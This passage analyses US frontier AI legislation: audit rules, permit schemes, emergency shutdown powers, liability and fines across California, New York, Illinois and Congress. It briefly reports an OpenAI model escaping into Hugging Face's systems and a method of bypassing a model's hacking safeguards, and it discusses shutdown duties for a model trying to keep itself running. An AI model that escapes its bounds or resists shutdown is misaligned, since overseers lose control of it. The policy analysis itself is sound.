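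The amendments won over some doubters. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, complained in committee that the first text would have let his next-door neighbour be an auditor (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). He signed on as a co-sponsor after legislators added the rules on competence. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Senate passed the bill 52–5 and the House passed it 110–0, sixteen days after the May text was filed. That gave opponents little time to organise.

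Bullock describes a sharp turn in the national debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its hacking abilities in April 2026, and that probably helped in Illinois. But California's legislators worked on SB 813 in the same climate, and the resulting law requires no audits. The national mood therefore explains less than the bargain in Illinois, where two leading developers accepted a narrow duty and sceptics got a later start and clearer rules. The record doesn't show which of these mattered most.

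### Objections, and Europe's exceptions

TechNet, an industry group, objected that Illinois would make private firms reach "highly subjective" conclusions about safety without national standards or certification. But checking whether a company ran a trial it had promised isn't very subjective, and the Illinois auditor doesn't have to decide whether the trial was good enough. TechNet's complaint about standards is stronger, because "generally accepted auditing standards" exist for company accounts but nobody has yet agreed on equivalents for frontier AI safety. Bullock, who supports audits, makes the same point and adds that the act gives no Illinois agency explicit power to write such standards.

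BSA, a trade association for software companies, opposed SB 813 on similar grounds. It warned that official recognition could favour particular methods before the field has matured, and wanted legislators to decide where verification is needed before creating a system to provide it. But auditors have little reason to develop methods until someone has to buy audits. Illinois's delay until 2028 is a compromise, because audit firms know that customers are coming and have about 18 months from the signing to prepare.

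Companies that sign the EU's code agree to have qualified outsiders test their most capable models, but the code deals with the shortage of evaluators by allowing two exceptions. A company can skip the outside test if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the code's risk assessment. It can also skip the test if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

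Illinois has neither exception, so a developer that can't find a good auditor must hire a mediocre one or risk a penalty. The European rule gives a developer that doesn't want to be tested a reason not to search hard. A drafter who wants the exception could require the developer to publish whom it approached and why each one was unsuitable.

Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, told Illinois senators that audits would be an expensive burden for firms with few or no lawyers. The $500 million revenue threshold exempts nearly all such firms for now. Kudon replied that AI companies are growing so quickly that $500 million soon won't be much money.

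Large developers worry instead that an audit report could guide regulators' investigations or become evidence in a lawsuit, risks that the law firm Cooley describes to its clients. The firm advises companies to consider how legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court, applies to their audits. If companies claim privilege widely, auditors may see fewer candid documents.

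Licensing could also burden researchers who test AI models without being hired to, and who often find flaws that companies have missed. A law that allowed only licensed firms to do this testing would stop many of them. Virginia's February bill avoided this by licensing only organisations that wanted to act as IVOs. SB 813 defines an AI auditor as someone who audits on behalf of a third party, so an academic working independently should not count as one. Neither bill protects independent researchers if a company cuts off their access or threatens to sue. Companies that sign the EU's code, however, agree to give certain outside evaluators free access to their models after release and not to retaliate against them for testing in good faith.

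## Licences, shutdown powers, liability and fines

An auditor can report that a company has broken its safety promises, but can't stop the company's next release or make it pay for harm. Some model statutes give those powers to officials and courts. State legislators removed most of these powers from their bills, but in 2026 members of Congress proposed new powers to stop a model.

### How the 2024 permit system would have worked

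The Center for AI Policy's Responsible Advanced AI Act of 2024 would have created a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to sort AI systems by how dangerous they were. Zvi's *RTFB* (2024), a section-by-section reading by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes four levels:

- Low concern: the final training run used less than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the later threshold in SB 53. The developer has no duties.
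- Medium concern: the run used 10²⁴ or more. The developer registers its training plan, tests the model every month, and must stop training and report if the model scores 80% on any of the act's danger benchmarks.
- High concern: the model has a capability that could pose a major security risk, or is at or near the frontier. The developer needs permits.
- Extremely high concern: the agency would have had 12 months to define this level and 30 months to write deployment rules for it.

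A company that wanted to build a data centre, train a high-concern model there and sell access to it would have needed four permits:

1. Hardware. This permit covers one particular collection of chips. The company explains how it checks its customers' identities and protects the site from hackers and thieves.
2. Training. The company states the most capable model it intends to produce, predicts how the model's abilities will develop, and explains what it will do if the results differ, including halting the run. It also plans for keeping the model from escaping.
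3. Model weights. The company may hold one particular set of weights, if it can show how it will prevent theft and limit access.
4. Deployment. This permit covers one final version of the model and one specified group of users. The company supplies evidence that the model behaves as intended, with plans for monitoring it and shutting it down.

For each application, the agency would pick three officials at random, called "AI Judges", to decide within 60 days with help from private technical evaluators. They could approve the application, reject it, ask for revisions or attach conditions, such as outside audits or compulsory insurance. A company that lost could appeal to a board and then to the courts. Four applications made one after another could take 240 days before any appeal, and adding a feature that the training permit didn't mention would require a new permit. Developers of narrow systems,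 such as weather forecasting models, could use a fast-track form of less than two pages.

Some of these ideas predate the group's draft. Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) presents the draft as corresponding to one part of an action plan that the consultancy Gladstone AI had written for the US State Department. So when a later bill resembles the act, both may have drawn on the same earlier work.

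### Criticism of the act, and the replies

Officials would score each application on a list of considerations, including the applicant's reputation, but the act set no pass mark. A company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars preparing without knowing what score it needed, and an administration could turn down a company it disliked.

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the system an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint" in a comment that Zvi quotes. Prior restraint means the government stops speech before it is published, which American courts rarely allow. The word "abjectly" goes too far because it is unsettled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech.

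Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another critic, pointed to clauses that weakened the checks on the agency. If Congress struck down one of its rules, the agency could reissue it after changing one threshold by 20%. For example, if Congress rejected a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, the agency could reissue the rule with a threshold of 1.2 × 10²⁴. Zvi, who supports most of the act, agrees that this clause should be removed.

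Replying to a later article by Chilson, the group's director points out in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (Green-Lowe, 2024) that the act exempted harmless systems such as weather models, and that the agency's emergency powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval. With that approval, an emergency could last up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. During an emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights or halt frontier development.

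This answers complaints that the act covered too much, but not the complaint about discretion. Zvi answers that one better, arguing that developers can find ways around fixed technical rules, so a regulator that can't consider whether a company is acting in good faith has to impose stricter rules on everyone. The disagreement is therefore about whether favouritism by officials is a worse risk than evasion by companies. A drafter can reduce the risk of favouritism by publishing minimum requirements and making officials give written reasons for any refusal.

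Open models would have had particular trouble getting approved. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor users, undo harmful modifications or shut down every copy, and the act made all of these factors in officials' decisions on deployment. It also required officials to weigh the benefits of openness and not to reject open models automatically. Zvi doubts that any high-concern open model could have passed.

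### What the 2025 version changed

The successor act dealt with some of these complaints. According to Center for AI Policy (2025), the act exempts both narrow systems and any developer that spends less than $1 billion on training. Private auditors would first certify that a model had adequate safeguards. A Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

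The auditors would do much of the technical work that the 2024 act gave to panels of officials, but the government would keep the final decision. The new act would also compensate innocent parties who lose money when the government intervenes in an emergency. The 2024 act would have tracked high-performance chips, while the 2025 release emphasises minimum standards for data centres, covering physical security, cybersecurity and checks on customers' identities.

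No frontier AI law in the United States requires a permit. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the Great American AI Act doesn't require government approval before deployment either. Licensing remains central, however, to the main draft by Chinese scholars.

The FRONTIER Act has a weaker requirement than a permit, closer to company registration. A large developer would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop or operate a frontier model. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to reject one because a model is dangerous.

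### SB 1047's shutdown duty and New York's release ban

California's SB 1047 would have required a developer to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before it started training a covered model. The shutdown had to stop training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. Legislators limited the duty to those copies after critics raised concerns about open models. The bill gave no official direct control over the shutdown, so the developer would normally have decided when to use it.

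No later state law has this duty. Senator Wiener may have dropped it with the rest of the old structure when he rebuilt his bill around the expert report. Ball's draft statute keeps a trace of the idea. It requires a company to state in its safety framework whether and how it can promptly shut down hosted copies, but a company that states it can't would still comply.

In June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its models, and the company took both offline for customers within about a day. Companies that host their own models can evidently cut off customer access already, so a legal shutdown duty would matter more for copies running inside the company, or for a model that was trying to keep itself running.

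The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act relied instead on its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. New York's legislators probably adapted the ban from SB 1047, which had nearly the same one. The company would first decide whether to release a model, but the state's attorney general could go to court to stop the release.

In the researcher's trial, a new model doubled an amateur's chance of making a biological weapon. Under the ban, the attorney general could argue that releasing the model was illegal whatever the company's framework said. The final law would instead require the state to identify a promise that the company had broken. Negotiators removed the ban in talks with Governor Hochul, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

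### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The U.S. House of Representatives text sets out the procedure:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The company first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
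2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making new findings.
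4. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

Until there is a final order, courts can hear only constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose its main product for six weeks without a judge considering whether the evidence was sound.

An order also covers modified versions of the model, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a company couldn't avoid the order by distilling the model into a new one. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

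The bill defines the trigger too broadly. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of mass harm. On a literal reading, a risk is "present" as soon as it exists, even if the harm is years away. The bill should require that the harm itself be likely to occur soon, perhaps before the company could fix the problem.

A rival bill from the same week would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that it deems capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. If the bill's test really is capability, it is much broader, since officials could say that most frontier models are capable of catastrophic harm in the wrong hands.

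In September, Senate negotiators were considering letting the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to a summary of the reporting in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary might be able to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. If a release depended on that proof, the requirement would be close to a permit. The negotiators had published no text, and by the end of the month *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled.

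### Why the power to stop a model came back

In 2024 Chilson called the Center for AI Policy's act the most authoritarian technology bill he had read. Two years later Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a bill that also included emergency powers. Those powers are narrower than the act's, since they don't allow seizure of weights or a general moratorium, and the wording is too different to suggest copying. Three events in 2026 probably influenced Obernolte's bill more than the earlier draft did.

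The first was the April announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model, which gave legislators a concrete danger to consider.

On 12 June the US government, without any AI statute, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for anyone who wasn't a US national. The government didn't publish the order, which Anthropic called an "export controls directive", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it couldn't check everyone's nationality.

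Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the order was justified. Anthropic said the concern was a narrow method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards on hacking tasks, and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to those concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

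Export law was also an awkward fit for the order. It can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the order targeted the models themselves instead of particular outputs, and that the Commerce Department's bureau has said potential access alone is not a release. The department ended the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

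The third event came in July, when an OpenAI model escaped into Hugging Face's systems. The sponsors of the Homeland Security bill cited the escape as their reason for proposing it.

The June order seems the best explanation for an unusual clause in the FRONTIER Act. It makes the bill's procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company that had seen a rival's models suspended by an unpublished letter would have good reason to want such a clause. But the bill doesn't mention the order, so the link is an inference from timing and content.

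The clause might not have prevented the June order, because it applies only when officials act substantially on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions, the announcement referred to "diversion risks", meaning that the technology might reach the wrong people (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). An official could give the same reason again. The clause could close this gap by covering any order that suspends a model on safety or security grounds.

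Even under the bill's procedure, an 18-day suspension could have ended while the order was still provisional. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days, and Anthropic could have seen the government's evidence at a hearing. But the only documents the Secretary has to publish are final orders and decisions to rescind an order, so the public might not have learned the official reasons until the suspension ended.

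The leading companies disagree about such powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that OpenAI's proposal, unlike Anthropic's, relies on an evaluator that couldn't block a release.

### Who pays for harm

An emergency order can prevent harm, while liability rules determine who pays for it afterwards. Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care.

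The Center for AI Policy's 2024 act provided for strict liability and favoured claimants in several other ways. Injured people and the government could both sue, and courts could award punitive damages, which punish the defendant on top of compensating the victim. Under joint and several liability, a victim could collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that its model was open source or that the model's behaviour was unforeseeable. The 2025 release uses the milder phrase "articulating a standard of care".

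SB 1047 was closer to a negligence standard because it required developers to take reasonable care. Only the attorney general could sue for a breach of its safety duties, and could seek damages as well as penalties. SB 53 has no such liability provision. The state can fine a developer for breaking its transparency rules, but a person harmed by a model must rely on law that predates the statute.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes the best-known case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Nobody yet knows how to make an advanced model reliably safe, so a developer could take every reasonable precaution and still cause great harm. Under negligence law, the victims would bear that loss. Strict liability would shift it to the developer, who would then have a reason to look for better precautions or delay a release.

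But no company can pay for a large enough catastrophe. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a model causes $5 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion catastrophe, and its developer could pay at most $100 billion. No court could collect the other $900 billion. On this reasoning, the court would add about one-thousandth of that amount, $900 million, to the $5 million in compensation.

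A court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and experts could disagree by a factor of a hundred. The punitive award would also be 180 times the compensation, but the US Supreme Court has said the Constitution will rarely allow a ratio of ten or more. A state legislature could tell courts by statute to make such awards but couldn't remove that limit. Weil also favours compulsory insurance, which avoids both problems but pays only up to the limit insurers are willing to offer.

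A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, took up the strict-liability part of the idea. It would have made a developer liable when its model injured someone who wasn't using it, if a person who had behaved the same way would have been liable. Because of that condition, developers would not have been liable for every accident in which a model played a part. The bill didn't pass. Its approach resembles Weil's, but that alone doesn't show who wrote the bill.

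Ball's draft instead favours the tradition of reasonable care, described in its findings as "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to a fast-changing technology. Under the draft, courts would consider how the developer distributed the model and whether anyone had "material control" over it when the harm occurred. Material control requires both the technical ability and the legal right to direct the system.

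If a criminal downloads an open model, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital, the developer probably has no material control at the time. Under Ball's draft, this lack of control would count in the developer's favour but wouldn't decide the case. The developer could still be liable under the 2024 act.

Negligence works best when a victim can point to a precaution the developer should have taken. Published safety frameworks help because a victim can use them to show that a competitor ran a test the defendant skipped. They don't help when the whole industry lacks an adequate precaution, which is the case Weil worries about most. A legislature that wants to protect open models could apply strict liability only to systems the developer hosts itself, and leave the rest to negligence.

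Interest in liability has returned in Congress too. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, protects the private organisations that would assess the largest developers. Victims of a catastrophe could sue them only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. This protection may persuade firms to enter the new market for assessments, but it also gives them less reason to be thorough.

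### Fines compared with revenue

In September 2025, legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the cut among the changes that answered opponents' concerns.

The table shows the maximum fines for such a company:

| Text | Maximum fine | Amount | Share of annual revenue |
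|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, then 30% for later violations | $100 million, then $300 million, if training cost $1 billion | 0.2%, then 0.6% |
| SB 53, before September 2025 | Fixed sum | $10 million | 0.02% |
| SB 53, final | Fixed sum per violation | $1 million | 0.002% |
| RAISE, June 2025 | Fixed sum, higher for later violations | $10 million, then $30 million | 0.02%, then 0.06% |
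| RAISE, final | Fixed sum, higher for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.002%, then 0.006% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1.5 billion | 3% |
| Great American AI Act draft | $1 million a day | $365 million for a full year | 0.73% |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $10 million a day | $450 million over 45 days | 0.9% |

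SB 1047's fine grew with the cost of the model, but the state could impose it only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The FRONTIER Act keeps the rate of $1 million a day for most other violations.

Suppose the company can release a model two weeks early by skipping a test it promised to run, and the model earns $20 million a day in profit. Skipping the test is worth $280 million. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine would deter it if it thought the chance of having to pay was more than about 19%.

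The effect of a daily fine depends on how long the violation lasts. If the violation ends when the company runs the test two weeks late, the fine is $14 million and missing the deadline is still profitable. If the company never runs the test and the violation continues for a year, the fine is $365 million and the company loses money. The FRONTIER Act treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, but doesn't specify whether a missed test counts as a continuing violation. A drafter who uses daily fines should specify this in the text.

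Prison terms may deter executives who would treat a fine as a business expense. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully breaks an emergency order could face up to ten years in prison. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 act went further, making it a felony that could bring 10 to 25 years to train a model after officials had rejected the application. But using or improving a frontier model without ever applying was a misdemeanour with a maximum of about a year. A company that expected a rejection would have been safer not applying, so a permit law should punish failure to apply at least as severely as training after a rejection.

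## Getting a bill through a US state legislature

California's legislators made most of their cuts to SB 53 in one set of amendments, a week before the Assembly voted on it. Anyone who wants to keep a provision in a bill needs to know who can change the text and when.

| Stage | Who can change the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The legislator, often with sponsor organisations | Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 with three sponsors |
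| Policy committee | Legislators and staff who follow the subject | The Assembly's privacy committee added audits to SB 1047 and SB 53 |
| Appropriations committee | Legislators who oversee spending | SB 1047 lost its new regulator |
| Floor | The bill's author, who needs votes and a signature | SB 53 lost its audits |
| Governor | Depends on the state | New York's governor negotiated cuts to the RAISE Act |

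California's governor can veto a bill but can't rewrite it, so bargaining with the governor has to finish before the last vote. New York's governor can bargain after the legislature has passed a bill, through a chapter amendment. Illinois's governor can return a bill with specific changes for legislators to accept or reject.

### Finding a legislator

Only a legislator can introduce a bill, and many model statutes never find one willing to do so. The Center for AI Policy seems never to have found a member of Congress to introduce its 2024 act or the 2025 successor. Soon after the group released the second act, its director publicly appealed for donations because the group was running out of money. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) still listed it as a supporter of SB 53 that September, but such lists can include organisations that wrote in months earlier, so the listing doesn't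 show that the group was still active.

The American Legislative Exchange Council can get its model bills introduced more easily because its members include state legislators, who can introduce them. Its Right to Compute Act would let a state restrict the lawful private use of computers only where the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, which is close to the strictest test American courts apply. Montana passed a law of the same name in 2025.

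Montana's law requires anyone who deploys an AI system that controls critical infrastructure to have a reasonable risk management policy. As with a safety framework, the company writes its own policy, but this safety duty falls on the system's user rather than the developer that trained the model. The shared name doesn't show whether Montana borrowed from the council or the council from Montana. Finding out would require comparing dated drafts.

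The council's act was also easier to pass because it mainly limits what governments can do, while the Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to create a new agency with power over the country's richest technology companies.

SB 1047 had a committed legislator from the start in Wiener, and its sponsor organisations kept working on it after he introduced it in February 2024. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote a public guide to the amendments and argued for the bill in the press. He told KQED that people didn't have to believe in a killer AI to support it, since ordinary hackers could use the same models to attack infrastructure.

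### SB 1047 in committee

The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. In June 2024 the Assembly's privacy committee made the bill stricter. Its amendments required outside audits starting in 2028 and removed an exemption that developers could have claimed for some models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). They also let a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, change the computation threshold starting in 2027. The committee's staff wrote that the requirements were "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to do similar risk assessments. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, all business groups, opposed the bill.

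The bill then went to the Appropriations Committee. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, offering to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. It objected mainly to letting the state judge a company's precautions before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic proposed letting companies write their own safety plans and punishing them for lying about them. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

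The committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* attributes the changes to talks with companies, academics and open-source developers. The table compares seven of Anthropic's requests with the amended bill and with the law California passed a year later.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
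|---|---|---|
| Create no new regulator | Division removed, oversight board kept | No new regulator |
| Let companies decide what their safety plans contain | Plans still had to meet a standard of "reasonable care" | Companies decide |
| After a catastrophe, consider the quality of the plan in deciding liability | Quality of the plan counts toward reasonable care | No liability rule |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Removed | None |
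| Remove customer checks by cloud companies | Kept | None |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents, not 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Don't extend whistleblower rules to contractors | Contractors still covered, with lighter duties | Employees only |

The August amendments met some of these requests. SB 53 met six of the seven but left out the liability rule, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. The company had offered to accept liability after a disaster in exchange for fewer rules beforehand, and California eventually adopted the lighter rules without it.

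The match doesn't prove that the letter caused the later changes. The most specific shared detail, the 15-day deadline, was already in Wiener's July 2025 draft of SB 53, before the last round of concessions. Wiener probably had the earlier objections in mind when he wrote it. Contractors lost their protection only in September 2025, when legislators were responding to several groups of opponents at once.

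One August change worked against Anthropic. Under the earlier bill, the division would only have issued guidance for auditors, but the amended bill required the Government Operations Agency to write binding rules. According to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), Anthropic complained about this change in its second letter, although it now cautiously backed the bill.

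Wiener acknowledged that he hadn't given every group all it wanted, but said he had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders" (Campus Technology, *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*, 2024). But his concessions won over only one developer, and only partly. CSET's *California's Approach to AI Governance* finds that most companies the bill would have covered, including OpenAI, had major reservations.

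### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, and the bill had easily exceeded that share in its first Senate vote, but California's legislature hasn't overridden a veto since about 1980.

In the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom warned that a law for only the largest models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules that were based on evidence and could keep up with the technology. But he agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted."

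If a drafter had followed Newsom's first two objections literally, the bill would have been very different from SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same computation threshold as SB 1047, puts its main duty on even fewer developers because of the revenue test, and regulates models regardless of where companies use them. It does more to meet his other demands, since it followed an expert review and requires officials to recommend updates every year.

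The veto message is therefore an incomplete guide to what Newsom would accept. The bills differ most in the burdens they put on developers. SB 1047 included a shutdown duty, a standard of care and audits, all absent from SB 53 as signed, and its fines were larger. The message does mention the risk of curtailing innovation, a point business groups had pressed hard. Encina Advisors (2024), in an analysis hosted by the California Chamber of Commerce's research foundation, found that 32 of the 50 most promising private AI companies were in California and warned that some might move to other states.

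### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to lead a working group on frontier models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer, and argued that governments should make developers disclose what they know about their models' risks. The group also recommended incident reporting, independent evaluation, and protection for whistleblowers who report dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

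Wiener's SB 53 had already passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, but that version dealt mostly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. It didn't yet include safety frameworks, so the vote is weak evidence of support for them. Wiener proposed the transparency duties in July, as *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) reported that week. The full package first went to a floor vote on 12 September, when the Assembly passed it by a preliminary count of 45 to 7.

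Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, which sponsored the bill, cited a report by the governor's own experts to argue for it. Their coalition's support letter matched each of the report's recommendations to a provision of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed the bill, also quoted the report. They pointed out that the experts had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, since small companies such as DeepSeek could build risky models.

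The opponents read the report correctly on that point, but legislators went against it. In September they raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also dropped the audits, although the report had favoured independent evaluation. The report helped Wiener pass a transparency bill, but it doesn't explain these late changes.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists more than a dozen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Several were small enough to escape most summaries:

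- A developer can defend a false statement about risk if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.
- Risk assessments for models that a company uses only internally go to the state in confidential summaries, instead of to the public.
- Cities and counties can't make their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Opponents won some changes, but they did not get the 60 days they wanted to correct a violation before facing a fine, or persuade legislators to leave whistleblower protections to existing law. Still, the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which had opposed SB 1047 outright, said they would drop their opposition to this bill if legislators amended it further. Anthropic supported the bill, along with labour unions, the University of California and dozens of advocacy groups. OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against it. Newsom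 signed the bill at the end of September.

Anyone reconstructing these events should check each document against the dated bill text. The Senate's final analysis summarises the September version correctly, but it also reprints statements in which Wiener and the sponsors still describe incident reports going to the attorney general, a provision legislators had already changed.

### New York cuts its bill after passing it

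New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of December to negotiate changes. Phillips-Robins and Singer pointed out in July that this left time for events in California to influence her. California enacted SB 53 in September, and in December Hochul signed RAISE on the condition that legislators rewrite much of it to match SB 53.

By then Hochul had a ready alternative that another large state had enacted and one leading developer supported. RAISE's sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had to accept changes or risk a veto. The changes removed the release ban and cut the maximum fine by 90 percent, but kept the 72-hour reporting deadline and added a new state office.

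Phillips-Robins and Singer, writing a month after the bill passed, found neither audits nor whistleblower protection in it. If they are right, legislators had removed both before Hochul's negotiations began, although her negotiators often get the blame for these two losses as well. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports instead that New York passed an audit requirement and then removed it after months of talks with heavy industry influence.

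The California privacy committee's 2025 analysis seems to contradict them, because it describes RAISE as protecting whistleblowers. But its footnote links to a numbered amendment of the bill, so the staff may have read an earlier text than the one that passed. If the clause was removed before the bill passed, later negotiations with the governor can't explain its loss, though companies could have lobbied the legislature too.

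### Illinois follows the template and adds to it

Illinois legislators modelled SB 315 on the California and New York laws, with help from some of the same people. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, one of the sponsors of California's SB 53, was among the advocates who shaped the Illinois bill, according to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. CSIS describes a wider pattern in which state legislators coordinated their bills and many of the same advocacy groups, some with the same funders, worked on several of them. Coordination and shared advocates are a more likely explanation for the similar texts than each state reaching the same wording independently.

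Illinois matched New York's fines. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that, besides the annual audit, Illinois added stronger duties on reporting concerns inside the company. It also restricted local governments more than California did, by reserving AI regulation to the state.

The politics had changed by 2026 because the largest developers already had to follow California's law and New York's was about to take effect. Most of the Illinois bill would therefore cost them little extra. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told a Senate committee in April that the three states could together "create a de facto national direction of travel". Legislators estimated that the three states made up about 40% of the American AI market. A company that wanted one set of rules had a reason to support the Illinois bill, even though it also required an audit.

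Opposition came instead from trade groups, including NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress. The five senators who voted against the bill were all Republicans. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 without using his power to send it back to the legislature. He blamed Congress's inaction on members "captive to special interests" that profit from an unregulated industry.

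Two other states have similar bills that hadn't advanced far by June 2026, when CSIS compared them. Michigan's HB 4668, from the Republican representative Sarah Lightner, includes annual audits and whistleblower protection but wouldn't make companies report incidents. Massachusetts's S 2630 follows SB 53 closely. It would make developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators but wouldn't require them to use any. Both legislatures' two-year sessions end around the turn of the year, and a bill that hasn't passed by then has to be reintroduced.

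### Why provisions disappeared

Industry opposition is the best-documented explanation for why bills lose provisions. California committee staff linked the September 2025 cuts to it, and the August 2024 amendments followed letters that asked for some of the same changes. Audit requirements survived in Illinois, where OpenAI had stopped opposing such bills, which also supports this explanation.

The explanation is weaker when it treats industry as a single group. The trade associations complained that SB 53 singled out large developers, yet one of the concessions raised the revenue threshold, which left even fewer of them with the main duties. Start-ups and their investors are more likely to have wanted that change. Venture capitalists had helped organise the campaign against SB 1047, according to a supporter of the bill quoted by Pluribus News.

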